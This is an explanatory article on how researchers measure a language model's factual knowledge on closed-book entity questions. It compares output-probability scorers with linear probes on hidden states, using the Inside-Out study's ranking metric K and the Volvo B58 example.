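# Internal and External Measures of Factual Knowledge on Closed-Book Entity Questions

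## What closed-book questions can and cannot show about a model's knowledge

A closed-book question asks a language model for a fact that it must supply from its parameters, the numerical weights learned in training, without documents or search. Researchers have long used such questions to estimate how much a model knows, usually by counting right answers. Since about 2022, some have also examined the numbers a model computes before it answers, and have found that these can separate right answers from wrong ones even when the model's output is wrong. A small literature covers how much the results of these two methods differ and whether the difference should be called "knowledge". Its central study is *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025).

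One question in the study by Gekhman and colleagues is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, and the gold answer (the one recorded as correct in the dataset) is Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Google's Gemma 2 9B, a model with about nine billion parameters, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Gemma would fail this question on an ordinary test. Yet a classifier that the researchers had trained on the model's internal activations scored both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every BMW answer. The wrong answer therefore doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or whether the fact failed to reach the output under this wording and this way of generating text.

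### How a model turns a question into an answer

Each fact in these studies consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Volvo B58, manufacturer, Volvo Buses). Wikidata, a free collaborative database, stores facts in this form, and one template per relation turns them into questions about the object. Grading is fairly manageable because each answer is the name of a single entity.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer and every token position it computes a vector of activations, and each such vector is a hidden state. In the account that Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) give in *Inference-Time Intervention*, each layer reads the current vector, performs a computation on it and adds the result back in. The last vector, h, then yields a probability for every possible next token:

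P(next token) = softmax(Wh + b)

Here W and b are learned parameters, and softmax converts raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The probability of a whole answer a to a question q is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it:

P(a|q) = P(a₁|q) × P(a₂|q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ|q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

A decoding rule determines how the model produces text from these probabilities. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and higher values flatten them, so unlikely answers appear more often.

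A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden state as input. To build one, a researcher feeds the model question-answer pairs labeled correct or incorrect, records a hidden state h for each pair, and fits weights θ so that sigmoid(θ·h) is near 1 for correct pairs and near 0 for incorrect ones. The model itself stays unchanged. This kind of probe is linear because it only takes a weighted sum of the activations before the sigmoid maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Because it does so little computation, it relies on information that is already in an accessible form in the hidden state. But as Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cognitive Dissonance*, a successful probe does not establish that the model uses that information when it generates text.

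### Why one answer is weak evidence

Greedy decoding can miss the answer that has the highest probability under the model. Suppose a model gives "John" a probability of 0.5 and "Margaret" 0.4 as the first word of an author's name. After "John", no surname gets more than 0.3, while "Atwood" gets 0.9 after "Margaret". Greedy decoding picks "John" and returns a full name with a probability of at most 0.15, even though "Margaret Atwood" has a probability of 0.36.

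When answers are short entity names, greedy decoding is almost as accurate as choosing the most probable of many sampled answers. Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of seven to nine billion parameters and found that, on average, greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of questions, while the most probable of 1,000 sampled answers was right on 22.3%. Other ways of scoring the output change the result much more. A single sample picked at random was right 13.3% of the time, and at least one of the samples was correct on 44.3% of questions. The share of facts that these models "know" therefore ranges from 13% to 44%, depending on the scoring rule.

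A model's score also depends on how the question is worded. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, asked models to complete sentences such as "Dante was born in ___", and found that for some relations a different sentence expressing the same fact gave better or worse results. They concluded that their score was only a lower bound on what a model knows. According to *How to Query Language Models?* (2021), Jiang and colleagues raised this lower bound in 2020 by finding paraphrases automatically and combining the results over many prompts. This significantly improved the scores of BERT, the masked-word model that had done best in the original test. By contrast, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of this work, reports that BERT's accuracy fell steeply when researchers added irrelevant statements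 or negation words to the prompt.

A right answer can also mislead, because it may be a guess. Gekhman and colleagues note that there are only about 200 capital cities to choose from, but billions of people who might be someone's spouse. Petroni and colleagues included a baseline that ignores the subject and always names the most frequent object for the relation. On many-to-many relations, this baseline was right on 22.0% of facts and BERT-large on 24.3%. BERT-large may not have been guessing in this way, but its score alone can't rule that out. On one-to-one relations the baseline got 1.8% and BERT-large 74.5%, which is much harder to explain as guessing. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) cites an extreme example from Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picks integers at random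 is right about three times in four.

A correct answer can also have more than one name or spelling. When Petroni and colleagues tested BERT-large on the political party of Gordon Scholes, it ranked "Labour" first and the gold answer "Labor" fifth, which counted as a miss under their scoring. Longer answers can be worded in more ways. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which split probability between them although they name the same man. A model that outputs "NYC" might also rate "New York City" below some wrong city.

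Even when wording and spelling are controlled, grading only a model's top answer discards most of the information in its probabilities. BERT-large ranked Rome first as the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, but the correct answer, Florence, had the same log probability to one decimal place. The model would get the same grade if it had given Florence no chance at all.

### From cloze tests to probes

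The early work already used rankings. Petroni and colleagues defined knowing a fact as predicting the missing word in a sentence that expresses it (a cloze test). They used only the model's outputs, and scored each model by where it ranked the right word among roughly 21,000 tokens. On facts from Wikidata, BERT-large ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time, in the top ten about 60% of the time, and in the top hundred about 80% of the time. The test covered only objects that fit in a single token, because longer ones require extra choices, such as how to normalize for length, that would have obscured the measurement.

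In another use of model outputs, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed a model a question and a proposed answer, then offered it the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". They called the probability the model gave to "(A)" P(True). For their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, answers that scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, the scores clustered near 50% and were poorly calibrated, meaning that they did not match how often the answers were correct. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped, mostly on short-answer tasks. Self-checking also improved faster with model size than answering did. A model's outputs can therefore give different indications of whether it knows a fact, depending on whether the prompt asks for an answer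 or for a check.

Work on hidden states began from a different worry, that a model trained to imitate people will reproduce their mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth in the activations without using any labels. They turned each yes-no question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no, and trained a probe to assign them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimize

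[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to one. Without the second term, the probe could satisfy the first by outputting 0.5 for everything. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe that did use labels reached 83.7%.

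The most suggestive experiment put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prefix had little effect on most of the other models, so this contrast rests mainly on UnifiedQA. The datasets are also an imperfect test of stored facts, since several ask for the sentiment or topic of a text included in the prompt. Features other than truth might also satisfy the probe's two conditions, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) cites work showing that the feature the probe finds need not be knowledge.

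In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on labeled factual statements. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a small neural network with three hidden layers that reads the activations of OPT-6.7b or Llama 2-7b at one of five depths. They trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on another, so it could not succeed by memorizing a topic. It still did not learn to recognize truth in general. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann showed that the classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. A linear classifier trained on both kinds largely avoids this problem and also works on new topics.

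By then it was common to describe models as having knowledge that their answers don't express. Li and colleagues reported a 40% difference between probe accuracy and generation accuracy for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Their best probe classified 83.3% of question-answer pairs correctly. The 40% difference is hard to interpret as a measure of unexpressed knowledge because the two accuracies come from different tasks. The probe sorts a finished answer into one of two classes, where guessing is right about half the time, while generation has to find a true answer among everything the model could write.

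Liu and colleagues tested output probabilities and a linear probe on the same task. They used each method to answer the same yes-no questions (BoolQ), science questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ) and true-or-false claims (CREAK). The methods disagreed on "Is Sting a police officer?", for example, where the output favoured yes and the probe favoured no.

| Dataset | Model | Output accuracy (%) | Probe accuracy (%) |
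|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 |

The probe scores higher than the model's outputs in every row, but the large margins all come from CREAK, where the outputs did no better than chance. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per experiment and thought it likely that better ones existed, especially for CREAK. A poor prompt would make the gap look larger than it is. The probe also had the advantage of training on many labelled examples, while the model had seen none. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and lost by 1.7 on BoolQ.

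The disagreements between the probe and the model's output were of three kinds. In many, the output was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure, so the probe's advantage came from better calibration. In others, each method did well on questions where the other had low confidence, and averaging the two beat the probe alone in four of six cases. It was rare outside CREAK for both to be confident and only the probe to be right, which is the pattern one would expect from a model that "knows better".

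Most of this research judged statements one at a time, and Gekhman and colleagues object that a classifier can do well at that by detecting uncertainty. For example, a hidden state might encode only whether the question is obscure. Models get obscure questions wrong more often, so a probe that gives every answer to them a low score will look accurate across a mixed set of the model's own answers. But it gives all the candidate answers to any single question the same score, so it cannot distinguish Volvo Buses from BMW. Even a probe that correctly rejects "BMW" may not score the right company above the remaining candidates.

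Testing for that requires many candidate answers to the same question, each scored separately from the output probabilities and from the hidden states. Liu and colleagues compared the two sources on the same items, but with only two options per question. Orgad and colleagues came closer in 2024, when they used a probe to choose among 30 answers that a model had generated. Gekhman and colleagues then set out to compare both kinds of score over the full range of plausible answers to a question, which no one had yet done. They defined knowledge as ranking the right answers above the wrong ones.

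## Knowledge defined as ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge for one fact at a time, with a subject s, a relation r and an object o. For the fact (France, capital, Paris), the definition uses four sets:

- Q(s, r) contains every way of asking for the object, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is the capital of France?"
- Ã(o) contains the plausible answers, meaning every name of every entity of the same type as the object. Here that is every name of every city.
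- A(o) contains the correct answers, which are the different names of the object itself, such as "Paris" and "The city of Paris".
- Ω(s, r, o) contains every pair of one correct answer and one plausible but incorrect answer, such as ("Paris", "London").

A scorer S takes a question q and a candidate answer a, and uses information from the model to return a number that should be higher for correct answers. For a single question, K is the share of pairs in Ω in which the correct answer a gets a higher number than the incorrect answer ã:

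K_q = |{(a, ã) ∈ Ω : S(q, a) > S(q, ã)}| / |Ω|

K for the whole fact is the average of K_q over every question in Q. K* is 1 if K equals 1, and 0 otherwise. If a scorer orders all the pairs correctly under one wording and 60% of them under another, K is 0.8 and K* is 0. To save computation, the researchers used a single wording per fact in their experiments, so K equals K_q. Sensitivity to wording was one of their reasons for defining K this way, but they did not test that part of the definition.

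Because K depends only on order, researchers can use it to compare scorers whose numbers mean different things, such as the probability of generating an answer and the output of a probe. Adding the same amount to every candidate's score for a question doesn't change K, so detecting that a question is easy or obscure doesn't raise a scorer's K. A scorer that assigns numbers at random gets a K of 0.5 on average, so a K of 0.5 indicates no useful ranking rather than partial knowledge of the fact.

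If a scorer has trained parameters, as a probe does, its training data must leave out the fact being tested. Otherwise K could reflect what the scorer learned instead of what the model stores. A scorer could also rate a string like "#%" above "Paris" and still get a K of 1. An extended definition in the appendix rules this out by setting K_q to 0 unless every plausible answer scores above every implausible string. Gekhman and colleagues expect any reasonable scorer to meet this condition. That seems doubtful for P(a|q), because a long and obscure city name can easily be less probable than a short non-answer such as "None", which their prompt for Llama and Mistral explicitly allows.

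### When knowledge counts as hidden

Hidden knowledge is a comparison between scorers over a dataset of n facts. Let T be one internal scorer, and let E be the set of all external scorers, those that use only the model's output token probabilities. The model has hidden knowledge of the dataset if

(1/n) Σ K(factᵢ; T) > max over S in E of [(1/n) Σ K(factᵢ; S)] + Δ

The margin Δ rules out differences that could be noise, and the study sets it with a paired t-test at the 0.05 level. Both sides of the comparison are averages, so a single question can illustrate hidden knowledge but can't establish it.

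Hidden knowledge requires only one good internal scorer, but that scorer has to beat every external scorer, including prompts that nobody has tried. No experiment can test them all, so a better external scorer could always refute a finding of hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues tested three external scorers: P(a|q), P(a|q) normalised for answer length, and P(True).

The distinction between internal and external scorers is also less sharp than the names suggest. A model computes its next-token scores as Wh + b, where h is its last hidden state. Because the vocabulary has far more tokens than h has entries, someone with the full list of next-token probabilities could, in principle, usually solve for h and apply a linear probe to it. Under the definition, that would count as an external scorer. The comparison therefore makes sense only if external scorers use the probabilities in fairly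 direct ways, as the three in the study do.

### The Volvo question, pair by pair

For the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", for example, Gekhman and colleagues list six candidate answers with the scores that each method gave them for Gemma 2 9B. Two of the answers are correct and four are incorrect, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Candidate | Correct? | Generation probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
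|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Generation probability, P(a|q), ranks "Volvo" above "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" but below "BMW". "Volvo Buses" has the lowest probability of the six answers, so it ranks below all four wrong ones, and K is 3/8. Length normalisation raises "BMW Group" from 0.001 to 0.114, just above "Volvo" at 0.110, which reduces K to 2/8. Both results are worse than random scoring would give on average.

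P(True) does better. "Volvo Buses" scores higher than BMW, BMW engines and Stellantis, and "Volvo" scores higher than BMW engines and Stellantis. But "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group" at 0.980, which counts as a failure because the definition requires a strictly higher score. With half credit for the tie, K would be 5.5/8.

The probe ranks the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, even though it scores both correct answers below 0.5. Used as a classifier with a cutoff of 0.5, it would reject all six candidates and be right about four of them. P(True) with the same cutoff would accept four candidates, two of them wrongly, and also be right about four. The two methods therefore have equal classification accuracy, but K is 1 for the probe and 0.625 for P(True). Some of the probe's margins are small, with "Volvo" scoring only 0.015 above "BMW Group", but K does not depend on their size.

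K also depends heavily on which candidates are in the set. If the only candidates were "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four methods would get a K of 1, which is why the researchers wanted many candidates, including tempting ones like "BMW". K depends on which names count as correct, too. If only "Volvo Buses" counted, there would be five pairs, and the four methods would score 0/5, 0/5, 4/5 and 5/5.

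Gekhman and colleagues require every correct name to score above every wrong answer because they think a model should know that both "NYC" and "New York City" are correct. This requirement is harder for P(a|q) to meet than for the other methods, because different names for the same company split the probability between them. A probe or P(True) can give each name a high score.

The example also doesn't show why the probe ranked the answers as it did. Both correct answers contain the word "Volvo", which appears in the question, and none of the wrong ones do. A scorer that preferred answers sharing a word with the question would also get 8/8. The probe may have used the fact that the B58 is a Volvo bus, but one question isn't enough to rule out that it just favored the repeated word.

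### K, accuracy and the area under the ROC curve

Accuracy depends only on the candidate that a scorer ranks first. If there are one correct and 100 incorrect candidates, and the scorer ranks the correct one second, K is 0.99 and accuracy is 0. Accuracy can also be higher than K when an answer has several names. With two correct and four incorrect candidates, a scorer that ranks one correct name first and the other last has an accuracy of 1 but a K of only 4/8. K* is closer to accuracy, and the two are identical when there is a single correct candidate and no tie for first place.

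The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is a closer relative of K. The curve shows, for every possible cutoff, what share of the correct answers and what share of the incorrect ones score above it. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, plus half the probability that they tie. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, apply this to answers to the same question. For a single question, then:

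AUC_q = K_q + ½ × (share of tied pairs)

On the Volvo question, P(True) has an AUC of 0.69 and a K of 0.625. A scorer that gives every candidate the same number has an AUC of 0.5 and a K of 0. Within a single question, only ties can make the two measures differ. Gekhman and colleagues also attribute differences to AUC's averaging over cutoffs, but that averaging gives the same area as counting pairs with half credit for ties.

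However, researchers usually compute AUC over a whole dataset, which changes its meaning. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. For the first question, nine responses are correct and all ten get a score of 1. For the second, one response is correct and all ten get a score of 0. The AUC over all twenty responses is 0.9, although the scores don't distinguish correct from incorrect responses to either question. For each question separately, the AUC is 0.5 and K is 0, because every pair is a tie.

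*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives the general relation:

AUC_pooled = λ × AUC_within + (1 − λ) × AUC_between

Here λ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that come from the same question. In the example it is 18 out of 100, so the pooled value is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988, or 0.9. λ shrinks as the number of questions grows. With 1,700 questions, roughly the number in each of the test sets that Gekhman and colleagues used, λ would be 1/1,700 if every question had the same numbers of correct and incorrect candidates. A pooled AUC would then barely reflect how well a scorer ranks answers to the same question.

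In real models too, the best-calibrated method can be worse at ranking answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of getting a confidence score from nine models on four sets of reasoning questions. Asking the model to rate its answer as 0 or 1 gave the best calibration, with an error of 0.005 after rescaling, against 0.030 for P(True). But when responses to the same question were compared in pairs, the correct one got the higher score in 52.2% of pairs with the 0-or-1 ratings and 62.3% with P(True). This within-question measure is nearly the same as K, except that it pools the pairs from all questions before taking the share, so questions with many pairs count for more, while K gives each fact equal weight.

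The size of the difference varies by method and dataset. Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of certainty, all based on next-token probabilities, on five models answering mathematics and science questions. Every measure was better at identifying the questions a model tended to get right than at identifying its right answers to a given question. For GPT-OSS-20B, certainty was close to useless for identifying right answers to a given question. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) found that the HARP detector's performance dropped noticeably more than that of two others when scored within questions on TruthfulQA. On TyDiQA-GP, all three detectors did about as well within questions as overall.

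### Whether ranking amounts to knowing

K measures ranking well, but calling that ranking knowledge is a separate claim. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compared research on language models with five definitions from philosophy. They say a model believes a proposition if it has high confidence in it relative to the alternatives. A K* of 1 comes close to meeting this definition of belief, since the correct answer outranks every alternative in the set. Because the answer is also true, K* is roughly a test for true belief.

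Most philosophical definitions require more. The philosopher Crispin Sartwell equates knowledge with true belief, but only if the belief fits into a coherent system. Fierro and colleagues turn this into a requirement that the model also believe whatever follows from the proposition, and believe nothing that contradicts it. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. On this strict definition, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. It does on a looser definition, which Fierro and colleagues base on J. L. Austin, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is true in most cases and a belief needs only to support mostly correct predictions.

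K doesn't test related facts. A model could rank "Volvo Buses" first and still rate "engine" above "bus" when asked what a Volvo B58 is. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that knowing Paris is the capital of France may require knowing that Paris is in France, and they leave testing related facts to future work. They don't claim that their definition is the only possible one, but they see it as useful because it comes with a procedure for computing it and measures internal and external knowledge in the same way. Those are good reasons to use K to compare scorers, but they don't settle whether a high K should count as knowledge.

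K also doesn't require justification, which many people consider essential to knowledge. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, and found that 49% of the philosophers disagreed with defining knowledge as true belief, while 52% of the computer scientists agreed with it. Both groups preferred a definition that also requires the belief to come from aiming at the truth, which 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists accepted. A probe that ranked "Volvo Buses" higher because of a shared word would not meet that definition but would still get a perfect K.

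A different objection is that K measures recognition, since the scorer only has to order candidates that someone else supplies. Gekhman and colleagues answer with comparisons to human language. People in a "tip of the tongue" state can't produce a word that they know, and linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does with it. These comparisons show that it is normal to speak of knowledge without recall, but they are not evidence that a language model's hidden states work like human memory.

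Some of the same researchers have since used a stricter definition. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) say that a model knows a fact only if more than half of its gradable answers are right on each of four questions. Two of the questions ask for the object and two, in reverse, ask for the subject. The model "encodes" the fact if it passes the same threshold on at least one of two tasks that supply the source text leading up to the fact. Correct multiple-choice answers count towards neither knowing nor encoding. When they had to produce the answer, 12 of their 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but none did appreciably worse when choosing from four options. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise associations that they fail to recall. K would treat this recognition as knowledge, whereas they treat it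 as a sign that the problem lies in recall.

Two definitions based on sampling don't consider the probe's perfect ranking and can give yet another result. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model has latent knowledge of a term's identifier if at least one of 50 sampled answers is correct. Applied to the Volvo question, this definition would make Gemma's knowledge depend on chance, because an answer with a probability of 0.012 has about a 45% chance of appearing in 50 samples. *KScope* (2025) classifies a model by which answers stand out as highly probable. Since "BMW" is more than 60 times as probable as any other candidate, Gemma would presumably be classified as having "consistent wrong knowledge".

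The word "hidden" can also mislead. *LLMs*, a United Nations University article about the study, is subtitled "They Know More Than They Let On", which suggests that the models are holding something back. The definition compares the averages of two kinds of scorer and doesn't involve intent. Gekhman and colleagues use "hidden" for facts that a model encodes but doesn't express. Calderon and colleagues suggest that such facts may depend on context, so that the right prompt would bring them out. If so, an external scorer could reach a higher K than the three in the study did, and some of the knowledge counted as hidden would no longer count. The Volvo example fits this explanation better than concealment. When asked whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, Gemma gave "correct" a probability of 0.980, and K fell short only because "BMW" and "BMW Group" also scored above 0.9.

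## How candidate answers are scored from outputs and from hidden states

Gekhman and colleagues gave every candidate answer four scores. Three use the model's output probabilities, and the fourth comes from a probe applied to one hidden state. The researchers inserted each candidate into the text themselves and recorded what the model computed, so they could score every answer the same way, even one the model never generates.

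### Generation probability and length

To compute P(a|q), the researchers write the candidate where the model's reply would go, along with the special tokens that would surround a real reply. One pass of the model over this text gives the probability of each token in the candidate, given the question and the tokens before it. The product of these n probabilities is the generation probability P(a|q), and its nth root is the length-normalised version:

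P_norm(a|q) = P(a|q)^(1/n) = exp[(1/n) Σ log P(aᵢ | q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)]

Suppose the question is who wrote a certain book. The model gives "Voltaire" a probability of 0.25 and "Jane" 0.2, and after "Jane" it gives "Austen" 0.9. If each word is one token, the scores are:

| Candidate | Token probabilities | Generation probability | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltaire | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
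| Jane Austen | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | √0.18 ≈ 0.42 |

Voltaire has the higher generation probability, but Jane Austen has the higher normalised score. Normalising removes the penalty for longer names, but it also inflates the scores of names with predictable later tokens. "Austen" is easy to predict after "Jane" whatever the question, which raises the average. The same happened with "BMW Group" in the Volvo example.

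The Volvo scores also imply that one-word answers count as two tokens, since normalising the 0.761 for "BMW" gives about 0.873, its square root. The second token is probably the marker that ends the reply. Without that marker, the probability of "Volvo" would include every reply that begins with "Volvo", so "Volvo Buses" could never have a higher generation probability.

A correct answer can also have a low probability because it is worded unusually, as Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They tested this on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with the answer options removed. Perplexity, the reciprocal of P_norm, generally did not predict whether a model's answer was correct, and was no more useful for stronger models. Entity names vary less than free-form exam answers, so the problem should be milder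 for Gekhman and colleagues' questions, but normalising for length does not remove it.

### P(True) and the two letters

P(True) needs a separate prompt. It contains the question and a proposed answer, and asks the model to return "A" if the answer is correct and "B" if it is not. The researchers take the model's raw scores for these letters as the next token, z_A and z_B, and apply the softmax to those two alone:

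P(True) = exp(z_A) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B)]

If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.3, "B" 0.1 and all other tokens 0.6, P(True) is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. Normalizing over the whole vocabulary would give 0.3, and the score would then also depend on how likely the model was to reply with either letter.

The formula simplifies to sigmoid(z_A − z_B), so the order of the candidates depends only on the logit margin. A bias towards "A" that adds the same amount to every candidate's margin inflates P(True) but doesn't change K.

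Letter labels can make a model reverse its answers, which is a worse problem than a constant bias toward one letter. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. With YES and NO as the labels, the logit margin of Qwen3-4B separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.979. When the prompt assigned "B" to supported conclusions and "A" to the rest, the AUC fell to 0.03 under one order of the options. The model still distinguished the two kinds of conclusion almost perfectly, but it swapped their letters.

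Gekhman and colleagues' prompt assigns the letters in the more natural order. P(True) also had a higher K than the other two output scorers in every setting they tested, so a complete reversal is unlikely. A milder confusion could still have lowered its K, and repeating the test with words instead of letters would be an easy way to check.

### Why scores stated in words were dropped

A model can also write its confidence as a number. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with probabilities from 0 to 1 and with scores from 0 to 1, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100. The results were poor, so they left these scores out of the main comparison. They noted that stated scores have mainly worked on reasoning tasks.

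Other results for verbal confidence on factual questions are mixed. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, asked three models of seven or eight billion parameters how certain they were of their answers to TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. The models' verbal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.57, while the average likelihood of the answer's tokens reached 0.76 to 0.86. But on MMLU, Kapoor and colleagues found that verbal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as their weaker trained methods, although it was poorly calibrated.

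K penalizes stated scores particularly heavily because it counts every tie as a failure. If a correct answer gets 9 out of 10 and so do 30 of the 100 wrong answers, K cannot exceed 0.7. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that models rating responses on a ten-point scale often gave several the same mark. It also tests probability-weighted ratings, which average the possible marks, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. Such ratings would rarely tie and would still count as external because they use only output probabilities. The comparison does not include them, but they are a plausible fourth external scorer to compare with the probe.

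### How the probe works

Gekhman and colleagues run the model over the same kind of text used for P(a|q), with the candidate in place of the model's reply, and record a hidden state h(q, a) as the probe's input. This state reflects both the question and the candidate. In early experiments they also took the hidden state from the checking prompt used for P(True), and the probe performed about equally well, so its advantage over P(a|q) doesn't seem to depend on asking the model to check the answer.

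The probe is a logistic regression on this hidden state, with learned weights w and a learned constant b:

T(q, a) = sigmoid(w · h(q, a) + b)

Training chooses w and b to minimise the following loss over labelled pairs, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

−[y log T(q, a) + (1 − y) log(1 − T(q, a))]

The researchers trained one probe for each layer of the model and kept the one that did best on a development set of about 190 to 200 questions. The training set had 2,000 questions, 500 for each of four relations (spouse, manufacturer, record label and author). Each question supplied one correct and one incorrect answer, giving 4,000 labelled question-answer pairs. The researchers trained each probe on all four relations together, after finding that separate probes for each relation led to similar conclusions.

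The researchers drew the training and test questions from separate parts of the dataset, then applied two filters to keep the tested facts out of training. They first removed any training question that also appeared in the test set. They then made sure that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, and vice versa. The second filter was for relations whose subject and object are the same kind of entity, such as marriage. If the probe learned from "Who is Umberto I of Italy married to?", a question about the husband of Margherita of Savoy would test the same fact in reverse.

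These filters allow the same answer to be correct for different questions, so a company could be the right manufacturer for one vehicle in the training set and another in the test set. The probe could learn to give higher scores to company names that are often correct, which would affect K by changing the order of candidates within a question. The wrong answers in the training set partly offset this, since popular names presumably appear among them too. The concern is smallest for spouse questions, because few people are the correct answer to more than one.

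### Training on facts the model knows

Gekhman and colleagues chose the training pairs using what they call knowledge-aware probing. They kept only questions for which the model's greedy answer exactly matched the gold answer, assuming that the model probably knows the fact in those cases. The greedy answer became the correct example. To get an incorrect one, they sampled 200 more answers at a temperature of 2, had another language model grade them, and picked one of the wrong answers at random. They discarded questions for which every sample was right.

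The high temperature produces more wrong answers, which a model rarely gives to a question it can answer. Suppose each answer is a single token, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 and two wrong ones 0.09 and 0.01. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. Wrong answers then make up about 30% of the samples instead of 10%.

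The reasoning behind this method starts from two facts about any training pair, whether the model knows the answer to the question and whether the candidate is correct:

| | The model knows the answer | The model doesn't know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The candidate is correct** | Known and correct | Unknown and correct |
| **The candidate is wrong** | Known and wrong | Unknown and wrong |

Knowledge-aware probing uses only the left-hand column, where the model has the information needed to tell the two answers apart, so its hidden states should be able to reflect the label. In the right-hand column, the label comes from the dataset and may correspond to nothing in the model. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) extends this criticism to probes in general, arguing that labels based on what people know are not faithful proxies for what a model has learned.

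Many earlier studies had a model answer questions and labelled its answers as right or wrong. Models usually answer correctly when they know the fact and incorrectly when they don't, so a probe can separate most of the right answers from the wrong ones just by detecting whether the model knows the fact. Detecting this doesn't help the probe rank several answers to the same question.

Two other studies suggest that this shortcut is available. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on hidden states recorded after the model read a question but before it generated anything. On models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, these probes predicted whether the coming answer would be right, and they worked on knowledge datasets other than the trivia questions used in training. Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict whether an answer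 was correct, then repeated the training with every answer replaced by an incorrect option but the original labels kept, so that only the question could help predict the label. These models did about as well as a probe trained on real answers, though significantly worse than models fine-tuned on real answers.

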